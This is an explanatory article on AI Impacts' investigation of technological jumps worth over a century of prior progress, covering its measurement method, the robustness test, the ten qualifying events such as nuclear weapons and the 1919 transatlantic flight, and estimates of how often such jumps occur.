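# AI Impacts' "large robust discontinuity": technological jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress

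## How AI Impacts measures a jump in years and decides whether it is robust

A large robust discontinuity is a single advance that moves some measure of technology forward by at least a hundred years of progress at its earlier rate and clearly breaks with the earlier trend. The term comes from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2020, Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported ten such events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. AI Impacts had looked for them to judge whether AI is likely to improve steadily or in sudden jumps.

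Whether advanced AI arrives gradually or in a jump affects how people should prepare. A steady rise would give societies time to adapt, as the science writer Jeremy Hsu noted in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, while a sudden one could leave them unprepared. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) argues that advanced AI arriving through a large discontinuity would be more likely to shift power, to come sooner than forecasters predict and to be dangerous. If a jump is likely, studying how to get warning of it matters more than studying when present trends will reach human ability.

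The first example was explosives. The amount of explosive needed to blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Grace estimated in *The Biggest Technological Leaps* (2015) that the first nuclear weapons made roughly 6,000 years of progress in one step. Some observers expected a comparable leap in AI, because software seems open to sudden insights and new algorithms can be used without building a factory. AI Impacts wanted a base rate for such leaps in other technologies, as a starting estimate to adjust with evidence about AI.

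In August 2015 AI Impacts began offering between $50 and $500 for a good example of a discontinuity (AI Impacts, 2015), an experiment that Grace announced in *Introducing research bounties* (2015). At that point it knew of two examples, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. The offer closed in November 2016. The project collected around ninety suggestions, some through the bounty and others by asking on Facebook and Quora or searching for abrupt-looking graphs. Several people worked on the cases from 2015 to 2019, and their methods varied somewhat until a late effort to make them consistent. Grace's 2020 report covers joint work with Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo.

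### Turning an advance into years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as of December 2019. The first step is to choose a measure, since progress from one invention can be measured in many ways. A new cotton gin, for example, might raise the amount of cotton cleaned per worker per day, lower the cost of clean cotton, or reduce injuries. The researchers favoured measures that looked likely to contain a discontinuity and for which they could find data. They passed over measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street, which rose when the household found a cheaper shop.

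AI Impacts then gathered the record over time, which they call a trend, from existing datasets or their own searches. For each date they entered the highest figure they were confident of, so a value between 10 and 12 went in as 10. If they knew only that progress had happened between 2010 and 2015, they dated it 2015. They did not measure a point if it had fewer than two earlier points or if they suspected earlier records were missing.

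For each remaining point, AI Impacts asked what the trend had looked like up to then. They expected a straight line or an exponential unless the data very clearly followed something else. They usually treated curves that did not bend upward as linear, and in ambiguous cases they leaned toward the exponential. The prior rate is the average rate between the first and last points of the stretch they chose; they did not fit a line to the data. The stretch did not have to begin with the oldest record. For example, if a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, they might measure an advance in 1992 against progress since 1967.

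The size of the discontinuity follows by arithmetic. For a linear trend:

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ prior rate − years since the last value

The prior rate here is the yearly gain, (last value − first value) ÷ years between them. For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the values:

discontinuity in years = (log of new value − log of last value) ÷ prior rate − years since the last value

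and the prior rate is the yearly gain in the logarithm. A result of 10 to 100 years is a moderate discontinuity, and anything from 100 years up is a large one.

AI Impacts illustrates the linear form with a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years, which is moderate. For the discontinuity to count as large, the measure would have to reach 810, a gain of 105 years of progress in five years.

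An exponential trend gives a smaller jump in years from the same figures. Suppose the measure had taken a century to climb from 400 to 600. A straight line between those points rises by two units a year, as before. An exponential grows by about 0.4% a year, and at that rate the step from 600 to 800 equals 71 years of progress, or 66 after the subtraction. The exponential gives the smaller discontinuity for any rising trend with the same end points, so AI Impacts is being cautious when it leans toward the exponential in doubtful cases.

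Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature, provide a real example. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists the highest known threshold as 35 kelvin in 1986 and 93 kelvin in 1987. The record had risen by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year since 1911, when the first superconductor was discovered, with a threshold of about 4 kelvin. At that rate, the gain of 58 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress, or 140 after subtracting the one year that had passed. This calculation assumes a linear trend. With an exponential trend through the same 1911 and 1986 points, the 1987 advance would be worth only about 33 years, well short of the century required for a large discontinuity.

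Subtracting the elapsed years avoids counting delayed progress as a discontinuity. If the measure in AI Impacts' example had stayed at 600 for a hundred years and then risen to 800, it would have been exactly on trend, and the discontinuity would be zero. The 1986 superconductor's jump was partly delayed progress. Its rise from the 1973 record of 23 kelvin equaled nearly 39 years of progress at the prior rate, but almost 13 years had passed, so the discontinuity was 26 years.

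Progress can also speed up permanently instead of jumping once. AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third point, only after two fast advances in a row. How readily researchers start new trends can determine whether they find any discontinuities. Land speed records contain none when measured against one straight line, but four, of 12 to 25 years, when the history is split into several lines. The type of curve matters too. The giant steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

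### What "robust" means

The size of a discontinuity in years is a poor guide to how surprising the advance was. When past records are few or don't fit a curve well, a new point that misses the best-guess line is unremarkable. So a researcher judged whether each discontinuity was a clear departure from an established trend, one well enough formed that the new point seemed to lie well outside its plausible continuations. AI Impacts calls the discontinuities that passed this test robust.

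Grace decided whether a jump was robust by personal judgement, as Grace (2020) states in *Discontinuous progress in history*, which points readers to a spreadsheet column headed "Clear trend divergence?". AI Impacts set no statistical cut-off and no set of alternative curves that a new point had to beat. Grace's one rule of thumb is that the more ambiguous the trend, the larger the jump has to be.

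One of the case studies, *Historic trends in bridge span length*, uses "robust" in a sense closer to a test. Researchers informally tried several straight-line extrapolations and found that five of the eight discontinuities in the longest bridge span survived all of them. Only one of the five, the George Washington Bridge of 1931, is among Grace's ten events. Two of the others, at 14 and 56 years, were too small to qualify. The remaining two were large, the Chakzam Bridge of 1430 at 2,230 years and the Great Suspension Bridge of 1834 at 403. Grace's standard, which was stricter at least for bridges, excluded them because the history of bridge spans is so uneven that only the George Washington Bridge looked to Grace clearly out of place.

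AI Impacts found 39 large discontinuities, caused by 29 events. Only 14 of these discontinuities, caused by 10 events, were robust. One event can cause discontinuities in several trends, as the pyramid of Djoser did: it accounts for three of the 14, in three overlapping records of structure height. Grace prefers to count events, since anyone can raise the number of discontinuities by defining additional, similar trends.

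### Large discontinuities that failed the test

The rejected cases show how AI Impacts applied this judgement in practice. The last column of the table compares each advance with the record before it.

| Advance | Date | Discontinuity (years) | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meidum pyramid | c. 2610 BC | about 1,000 | 1.5 |
| Chakzam Bridge | 1430 | 2,230 | 1.9 |
| Columbus's second voyage | 1493 | 1,465 | 1.8 |
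| Books produced per century | 1500 | 180 | 6.4 |
| Balloon altitude | 1803 | 1,693 | 1.8 |
| Eiffel Tower | 1889 | about 10,000 | 1.8 |
| V-2 rocket | 1942 | 120 | 2.0 |
| Argon flash | 1943 | about 1,000 | 45 |

Six of the eight at most roughly doubled the record, and they score hundreds or thousands of years because earlier progress was so slow. The Meidum pyramid in Egypt is typical. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* lists the previous record as the pyramid of Djoser, which was 62.5 metres high and about forty years older. The tallest structures had taken more than seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to that height, or about 0.034% a year. At that rate, the rise to Meidum's 91.65 metres would have taken about 1,100 years. But because Djoser was itself a discontinuity of about 9,000 years, nobody could confidently predict what would come next, so Grace judged Meidum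 not robust.

The Eiffel Tower has the largest figure in the table, but that figure may also be the least robust. The record height had grown by an average of about 1.4 centimetres a year over nearly twelve thousand years, and the tower added 131 metres. The rule about elapsed time does not help here, because it counts from the previous record, which the Washington Monument had set only five years earlier by narrowly beating the old one. When AI Impacts instead tracked the tallest freestanding structure still standing at each date, which brings in a series of church spires, the tower's jump shrank to 54 years.

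AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* counts Columbus's second voyage as a jump of 1,465 years. It had only two earlier crossings to compare the voyage with, one from about the year 1000 and Columbus's own of 1492, and two is the fewest that the method allows. Columbus averaged 3.3 knots on his first voyage and 5.8 on his second, but we can infer little about shipbuilding from that difference.

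Altitude was hard to assess partly because records were missing. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) lists a balloon at 4,000 metres in 1784 and another at 7,280 metres in 1803, but the researchers did not search thoroughly for flights in between. They reasoned that even if balloonists had gained height evenly over those years, each year would have brought an extra 85 years of progress at the earlier rate, so a large discontinuity very likely occurred somewhere in the gap. However, that earlier rate was based on guesses about how high ancient kites flew and how far a gunpowder explosion threw debris in 1280, so there was no established trend for the jump to break.

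The V-2, a German rocket of the Second World War, is a more borderline case. It doubled the height reached by the Paris Gun, a 1918 artillery piece that was itself 227 years ahead of its trend. Measured against a linear trend, the V-2 was 120 years ahead. An exponential curve through the same end points reduces the jump to about nine years, too few even for a moderate discontinuity, which is consistent with the judgement that the jump is not robust.

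Grace's rejection of the argon flash, a very bright artificial light source, is harder to reconcile with the other decisions. The flash was about 45 times as intense as the previous record, a jump worth about 1,000 years of progress if the earlier trend is treated as exponential and more than 100,000 if it is treated as linear. That trend was certainly thin, with only a few records in more than two thousand years, but Grace accepted the pyramid of Djoser after a similarly thin trend and with less than a fivefold gain. By Grace's own rule of thumb, the argon flash looks at least as strong as Djoser. Grace also accepted the second transatlantic telegraph cable, although like Meidum it came directly after another large discontinuity. The cable has a better case, since it carried a short message almost eighty times as fast as the first cable. Grace allowed for slips of this kind, and would not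 have been surprised if more work changed one or two items on the list, but would have been surprised by more than three additions or removals.

Readers are most likely to dispute AI Impacts' decision not to count printing as a robust discontinuity. Book production in western Europe was 180 years ahead of its trend in 1500, soon after the press came into use. But it had also been 162 years ahead in 900 and 135 in 1200, with no comparable invention to explain either jump. Grace wrote that with one data point a century, a noisy trend will sometimes run a hundred years ahead of the best guess. The press more clearly changed the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

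Nuño Sempere, who separately studied discontinuities in ship size and in the time needed to sail round the world, objected that the "robust" filter excludes jumps that probably happened but lack good data. Sempere's main example was the fall in book prices after printing reached Europe. AI Impacts used the filter because it wanted clear departures from established trends and was less interested in trends that nobody could have extrapolated with confidence.

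Sempere wanted to know how often technologies jump, so leaving out a real jump because its records are poor is a loss for that purpose. AI Impacts wanted cases in which an observer with the earlier data would have had good reason to be surprised. Book prices had a problem even before the robustness filter was applied. They had dropped about as sharply not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment, and AI Impacts could not tell whether the later fall amounted to a discontinuity of even ten years. A looser standard of robustness would therefore not have added book prices, but it would have added the argon flash and probably Columbus's second voyage.

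## The ten events that passed both tests

The ten events on Grace's list range from an Egyptian pyramid to a superconductor discovered in 1987.

| Event | Date | Measure | Discontinuity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | about 9,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size, by cargo capacity and by weight | 416 and 407 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
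| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and of military payloads across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
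| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

The figure of 9,000 years for the pyramid comes from AI Impacts' detailed tables; the project's summary gives only a lower bound of 1,000. Grace also found five moderate robust events: HMS *Warrior*, an iron-hulled British warship of 1860; the Eiffel Tower, measured against other structures standing at the time; the Fairey Delta 2, which broke the airspeed record in 1956; small pellets shot into space in 1957; and the Burj Khalifa, which became the tallest building in 2009.

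Six of the ten large jumps have a reasonable explanation, but the causes of the other four (the pyramid, the bridge and the two cables) are less clear.

### Thresholds of range and speed

Until 1919 the fastest way across the Atlantic was by ship. Passenger liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing, and their speeds had risen slowly for about eighty years. In June 1919, after the *Daily Mail* had offered a large cash prize, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland. They took around 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, about four times the liners' record.

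Planes got faster for sixteen years before one could fly far enough to set a transatlantic record, so all those gains showed up in the record at once. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liner averaged in 1909. Grace calculates that if the plane could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But the first planes flew a few hundred feet, and a non-stop crossing takes a range of about 1,600 miles.

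In its study of passenger crossings, AI Impacts suggests instead that a fundamental change in the means of travel caused the jump. Grace's explanation fits better, because the Wright brothers' plane was just as fundamental a change, but its speed alone would hardly have disturbed the trend.

The data from the decades before the flight are good, because shipping companies wanted the title for fastest crossing and the list of winners from 1841 to 1909 is dense. The data for 1493 to 1841 are much worse. The fastest known crossings in that period come from a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages, which yielded only three records, all suspicious outliers. However, AI Impacts found that replacing these with slower, more credible voyages did not seem to remove the later discontinuities.

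The intercontinental ballistic missile also had to cross a threshold, but it could only cover the required distance by flying fast. The Soviet R-7 made its first successful test flight in August 1957. AI Impacts counts any system that could have carried a weapon across the Atlantic, and until then the fastest were piloted aircraft. A Lockheed Constellation flew at 288 knots in 1945.

A ballistic missile burns its engines early in the flight and then coasts, like a thrown stone, so its range depends on the speed it has reached when the engines stop. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile launched at the best angle, 45 degrees, travels this far:

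range = speed² ÷ *g*

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. To cover 1,600 miles, the missile must start at about 5 kilometres per second, which means a horizontal speed of about 7,000 knots. Any ballistic missile able to cross the Atlantic would therefore do so more than twenty times as fast as the Constellation.

The R-7 missile was almost certainly a large discontinuity, though the figure of 500 years is rough. AI Impacts was unsure how fast the missile flew, and put its speed at 5,000 knots or more, probably nearer 10,000. For the discontinuity to be worth less than a century of progress, the missile's horizontal speed would have to be below 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would come down within 300 kilometres.

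The jump in transatlantic speed was not inevitable, since aircraft could in principle have reached missile speeds first. However, Grace argues that someone watching the trends for both planes and rockets could have predicted it. Rockets were gaining speed faster than planes, and by the time they had intercontinental range, they were bound to be far faster than the existing record for crossing the Atlantic.

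### New physics and new materials

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. "Fat Man", the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. This added about eleven more doublings, or about 5,500 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives about 7,000 years, using more exact figures, and other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000. If anything, these estimates understate the jump, because the nuclear weapon's weight includes the whole bomb while the figures for older explosives cover only the explosive material.

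AI Impacts thinks the more important cause of the jump is the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. Older explosives release energy from chemical reactions, while a nuclear weapon releases the far greater energy that holds atomic nuclei together. For the same reason, AI Impacts would expect a dramatic jump in the density of stored energy if nuclear fuel replaced chemical fuel. People sometimes attribute the jump in explosives to the chain reaction, which cannot start without a critical mass of material, but AI Impacts thinks this mattered less.

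The speed of the Manhattan Project also mattered. A few years before the first nuclear bombs, even physicists generally thought them impossible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* The United States began trying to build them almost as soon as it realised they were feasible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* infers that they were already worth building when scientists discovered them, so there was no long period in which people understood the idea but couldn't justify the expense. The project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

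Explosive power per dollar had not jumped by 1946, and nuclear bombs were perhaps worse than earlier explosives on this measure. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that the energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 from TNT itself in 1920 and $5,600 from ammonium nitrate, another common explosive. The same energy cost $16,800 from one more Fat Man-type bomb, or $111,000 if development costs are spread over the nine bombs built by 1946.

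These estimates are weak. The $16,800 figure rests on an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot Charles Sweeney, just before take-off, what the bomb cost, and Sweeney answered about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of a conventional bomb, so they make the older weapons look cheaper than they were. AI Impacts also lacked a longer record of prices from which to calculate a trend. By 2013, an American plan for 3,000 new weapons implied a cost of about $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, so nuclear explosives may have become very cheap later.

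The superconductor was also a scientific surprise. In 1957 physicists developed a theory of superconductivity that they thought ruled it out above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller found a superconductor slightly above that limit. It was the first cuprate superconductor, a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, whereas earlier researchers had mostly studied metal alloys. Their discovery mattered more for theory than for the temperature record. The large jump came a year later with another cuprate, YBa2Cu3O7, which superconducts at up to 93 kelvin.

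Other cuprates raised the record to around 125 kelvin by 1988. After YBa2Cu3O7, the record rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the prior rate, so the discontinuity was partly the start of a period of faster progress. Sources differ slightly on the temperatures and which compounds came first, but Grace doubts that this affects the result.

Grace was unsure whether discoveries in basic science tend to produce discontinuities, because a quick look at a list of scientific advances suggested about 70 of similar importance in the twentieth century. Penicillin is on that list, and AI Impacts found no discontinuity in American syphilis cases or deaths when it arrived. If only two of the 70 advances led to large jumps, basic science would not be a good predictor of discontinuities, but AI Impacts did not go through the 70 one by one.

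### Extremes that someone paid for

The *Great Eastern* was an iron steamship 211 metres long, designed by the engineers Isambard Kingdom Brunel and John Scott Russell. It had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts it at 22,990 tons by an old measure of cargo capacity calculated from a ship's length and width. The largest British warship of 1852 measured 3,759 tons.

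AI Impacts had no long record of the largest ships of all kinds, so it compared the *Great Eastern* with the Royal Navy's biggest battleships. This is probably a minor flaw. Three years before the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the world, the liner *Persia*, was only about 4% bigger than the largest warship. The record for all ships can never have been below the record for warships, so the trend for all ships can't have been much steeper than the navy's.

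The choice of curve is a bigger problem. The navy's ships grew faster and faster, more steeply than an exponential. AI Impacts found that they roughly fit a hyperbola:

1 ÷ tonnage³ = *c* × year + *d*

where *c* and *d* are constants. The right-hand side shrinks each year and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted tonnage becomes infinite. On this curve a ship of any size at all is due by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 can be at most 11 years early. The *Great Eastern* gets the full 11 years. By weight, where the curve reaches infinity slightly later, it gets 13.

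Under the hyperbola, no ship could have scored higher than 11 or 13 years, so the fall from 400 years doesn't show that the *Great Eastern* was nearly normal for its time. The hyperbola also failed soon afterwards, and nobody built a larger ship for more than forty years. But the hyperbola fits the navy's record so well that no discontinuity of more than ten years remains. Exponentials are more common, but that alone is a weak reason to dismiss the hyperbola, so the *Great Eastern* is one of the less secure events on Grace's list.

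Sempere, in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, puts the ship only 41 years ahead in length, because a longer ship appeared in 1899. AI Impacts got its 400 years by projecting the earlier rate forward, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Length also makes the ship look less extreme, because a ship 1.8 times as long as another of the same shape has almost six times the volume.

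Iron hulls made such a ship possible, as wooden ships were close to their structural limits. But the *Persia* was iron too, and nobody had needed a ship six times as large. The *Great Eastern* could carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling, but there was never enough traffic to run it on that route. Its first voyage to America brought in $120,000, but the company had expected $700,000. As far as Grace could tell, the ship existed because Brunel thought it was a good idea. Sempere takes it as evidence that one person who explores freely or ignores economic incentives can cause a sizeable discontinuity.

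The Paris Gun also sacrificed ordinary usefulness for extreme range. The German army used it in 1918 to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from about 75 miles away, and its shells rose to 42,300 metres. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Nobody was trying to set an altitude record, so the jump may reflect a change in what an army wanted more than an advance in technology.

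The gun is the event most likely to drop off the list, because AI Impacts' altitude record seems to be missing important entries. Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, but AI Impacts lists a balloon at 7,280 metres (about four and a half miles) in 1803. AI Impacts relied on a list of aviation records that included some unmanned balloons, but was not sure whether the list included all of them. In September 1910 an unmanned weather balloon reportedly reached 30,400 metres over South Dakota, and another soon reached 37,000 metres over Pavia, Italy.

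If those reports are right, the Paris Gun beat the record by only about a seventh. At the average rate of progress since the 1803 balloon, its extra 5,300 metres would be worth about 20 years of progress, before subtracting the time that had passed since the Pavia flight. AI Impacts thought it unlikely that missing data could reduce the gun to less than a moderate discontinuity, but counting the weather balloons would probably put it at the low end of moderate at best.

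### The cables, the bridge and the pyramid

The telegraph cables resemble the first transatlantic flight. Telegraphs already worked on land, but their speed did not count in the transatlantic record until someone laid a working cable under the ocean. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* notes that this measure leaves out systems that work only on land or over short distances, and AI Impacts expected it to be more prone to jumps for that reason. The parallel is only likely, because AI Impacts did not trace the progress of land telegraphs as Grace did for planes.

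The size of the first cable's jump depends on the length of the message. In 1858 the cable took about 16 hours to carry 98 words, roughly six words an hour, while the fastest steamships took about nine days to cross the Atlantic. A ship would therefore have been quicker for anything longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a message of 140 characters, which the cable would have carried in around four hours. The 2,085 years is a fair measure of progress in sending short urgent news, but the cable would not have delivered a long report any sooner than a ship.

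The first cable failed after about six weeks, and no other cable worked until 1866. AI Impacts measured the 1866 cable against the first, but its jump would have been even larger if measured against ships, the fastest service available during the eight years between them. Much of the delay came from a lack of support. Cyrus West Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866, put in substantial money and kept finding more. Grace thinks Field may have made fast transatlantic messages possible years earlier, though without much effect on the size of either jump.

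The *Great Eastern* laid the second cable, but Grace doesn't think one discontinuity caused the other, because other ships had laid the first cable and there was no sign that Brunel had cable-laying in mind. Grace suggests, more speculatively, that the period was unusually favorable to determined individuals with expensive ideas.

Demand and a new theory of design are partial explanations for the George Washington Bridge's long span. According to Structure's *Othmar Ammann’s George Washington Bridge, NYC*, the spread of suburbs and cars around New York led to a public outcry for more roads and bridges. In 1924 the engineer Othmar Ammann responded with a design whose main span was more than twice as long as that of any earlier suspension bridge. The new theory held that the weight of a long deck would itself resist movement, so the deck could be much less stiff. The bridge opened with a span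 about 350 times the thickness of its deck, when a ratio of about 60 was normal. Grace was still not sure why the span was so long.

The bridge's jump of 132 years is the smallest of the ten and is close to the 100-year threshold. AI Impacts warned that the sizes of jumps in bridge span depend on the choice of trend line, and a slightly steeper line would make the bridge a moderate discontinuity.

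The Pyramid of Djoser has a much larger margin. It was 62.5 metres tall, and the previous record was 13. Grace had doubts about the 13 metres, which is the height of a Mesopotamian platform, the Anu Ziggurat, without the temple on top. The temple looks about as tall as the platform. If the previous record was 26 metres, the pyramid would still easily be a large discontinuity, representing about 3,700 years of progress instead of 11,500. Both figures are before subtracting the years since the ziggurat.

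Neither Grace nor AI Impacts explains why Egyptians started to build so high. Djoser's pyramid was the first of five record-breaking pyramids in about a hundred years, so Grace sees the jump as the beginning of a period of faster growth. The last of the five was 146.5 metres tall, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311.

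## How common such jumps are in technology

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32%). Each trend was often tracked over centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year, or from any one invention, is far smaller.

Ten events caused 14 such discontinuities because the pyramid of Djoser counts in three trends, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight count in two each. The 14 discontinuities fall in 12 trends because two trends jumped twice. Message speed jumped with each of the two telegraph cables, and military payload speed jumped with the 1919 flight and again with the R-7 missile.

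Grace puts the number of trends at 37 at the start of the 2020 report and at 38 in its summary. The results page of AI Impacts gives 38, and the share rounds to 32% either way. Looser standards give higher shares:

| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one | Trends with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, from 10 years up | 88 | 20 (53%) | 14 |
| Large | 39 | 15 (39%) | 10 |
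| Robust | 20 | 16 (42%) | 4 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 (32%) | 2 |

Discontinuities tend to cluster in the same trends. Of the 20 trends with at least one, 14 had two or more. This is partly because when two advances come in quick succession, AI Impacts measures the second, such as the Meidum pyramid, against the old, slower rate of progress and often counts it as another discontinuity.

### Rates per year, per data point and per unit of progress

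The average trend had a large robust discontinuity about once every thousand years. These jumps accounted for 1.4% of new data points and 14% of total progress.

The yearly rate of large robust jumps depends heavily on how it is averaged across trends. The superconductor record has one such jump in about eighty years, a rate of 1.2% a year. The record of tallest structures has one in about twelve thousand years, a rate of 0.008%. The average of those two rates is about 0.6%, but two jumps in a combined 12,080 years come to less than 0.02% a year. AI Impacts averaged the rates, which gives a short trend as much weight as a long one. Pooling the years of all the trends gave a rate of around 0.02%, but AI Impacts warned that thousands of early years with poor data heavily influence that figure.

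Both figures probably understate the rate in recent times. Eleven of the 14 discontinuities happened after 1800. Even if all 38 trends had run without a break from 1800 to 2020, eleven jumps would be a rate of 0.13% a year per trend, and many of the trends cover a much shorter period. Grace suggests that better records or faster progress may explain why most of the jumps came after 1800. But the rate doesn't seem to have kept rising since then. Seven of the nine robust events since 1900, including the moderate ones, happened by 1960.

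The 1.4% figure depends on how many small advances the researchers recorded. Recording more of them would have lowered the percentage without changing the number of jumps. Among trends with at least one large robust discontinuity, the figure is 4.9%.

The 14% is also an average across trends, most of which had no large robust jump and so count as zero. In the trends with at least one, such jumps account for 38% of progress. In the extreme case of explosives, the first nuclear weapons account for more than 99.9% of the gain in power up to 1945, or about 85% if the gain is counted in doublings. Measuring all the trends on a logarithmic scale like this raises the average only from 14% to 16%.

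### Why 32% is a loose upper bound

AI Impacts wanted to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find and when they tend to arise, so it chose cases without a formal procedure. It favoured trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and left about fifty of its roughly ninety suggestions unexamined or unfinished, many for lack of data. It describes the resulting set as "heavily skewed" towards large discontinuities and treats their frequency in the set as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

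People were often wrong about where the jumps would be, which partly determines how far the true rate lies below 32%. Someone suggested breech-loading rifles, but other guns of the time already fired about as fast. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 seem to have been more than a thousand years ahead, though AI Impacts may have missed earlier machines. Grace also found many discontinuities where the researchers weren't particularly looking for them. Deliberately searching for jumps probably still raised the 32%, but perhaps by less than one would expect.

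Incomplete histories, by contrast, can make jumps seem rarer than they are. AI Impacts judged progress in image recognition from two years of results in one competition, and progress in chess programs from 1984 to 2018, so the count excludes any jumps outside those periods. The 32% is therefore a plausible upper limit for the chance that a typical trend jumps during a period like those AI Impacts studied, but not necessarily for the chance that it ever jumps.

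Many of the trends overlap. Four of the ten events come from three measures of transatlantic speed, and the three height trends that the Pyramid of Djoser broke were identical at the time. The evidence is therefore weaker than 38 independent trends would provide, but the overlap doesn't seem to have inflated the percentage, because many of the trends without a large robust discontinuity overlap too. For example, AI Impacts measured particle accelerators in three ways and syphilis in four, and found no such discontinuity in any of them. Of AI Impacts' 21 case studies, 9 (43%) have a large robust discontinuity. If the three transatlantic studies count as one, the figure is 7 of 19 (37%).

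### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

A fairer estimate needs technologies that nobody chose for their jumps. In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) assessed 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including aviation, condoms and roller coasters. Wikipedia's editors probably weren't thinking about discontinuities when they compiled the list, though they have their own biases.

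Sempere judged whether each technology had ever jumped, mostly by reading its Wikipedia article, and answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. Sempere called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the sample: aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors (only a "maybe" for having jumped) and the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

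This sample is more representative than AI Impacts' trends, but its measurements are much rougher. Sempere did not calculate the size of jumps in years of earlier progress, so a "big" discontinuity may be worth less than a century. Sempere also warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them. People can measure a whole technology in many ways, so it has more chances to show a jump than a single trend does.

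To compare the two studies, Sempere assumed that a third of the 12 big discontinuities would turn out to be large and robust if investigated thoroughly. That leaves 4 of 50, or 8%, which Sempere rounded to about 10%. Sempere thought AI Impacts' "robust" filter was too strict, so the 10% is an estimate of what AI Impacts would find rather than how often technologies really jump.

Sempere also estimated a yearly rate, which depended on the starting date. The 12 technologies took an average of 1,055 years from their first mention to their first big discontinuity, or about 0.1% a year. If printing is left out and the count starts in 1750, or when the technology began if that was later, the average wait falls to 88 years, or about 1% a year. This average includes only technologies that eventually jumped. If about one technology in ten ever has a large robust jump, the rate for technologies in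 general is again about 0.1% a year. This matches AI Impacts' figure, but both estimates are too rough for the agreement to mean much.

For AI, Sempere raised the 10% to 30%, with a yearly chance of perhaps 2% if AI is the kind of technology that has such jumps. One reason was that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a discontinuity. Other commenters disagreed, because GPT-3 predicted text about as well as one would expect from earlier models. Sempere said the adjustment was not principled and might change substantially with more thought, so the 30% is best read as a personal forecast.

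A researcher at AI Impacts thought the 8% reasonable but possibly too high, and described AI Impacts' selection in five stages:

1. all technologies;
2. those that someone suggested might be discontinuous;
3. those that still looked promising after a little research;
4. those that proved to be more than ten years ahead of their trend;
5. those whose jumps were especially large and not very sensitive to the method.

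AI Impacts' 32% is the share of stage 3 cases that reached stage 5, and Sempere's 24% is roughly the share of stage 1 cases that would reach stage 3. Multiplying the two shares gives about 8%, the same as Sempere's estimate.

The researcher then checked the eight technologies that both studies covered. Sempere had called seven of them plausibly big discontinuities and the eighth a possible medium one. AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. Leaving out the possible medium case gives 3 of 7, or about 43%, which would suggest that the 32% is too low. But some of Sempere's categories, such as robotics, contain many technologies, and a broad category might well include a jump even if jumps are rare. The researcher therefore expected the rate for a single technology to be substantially lower.

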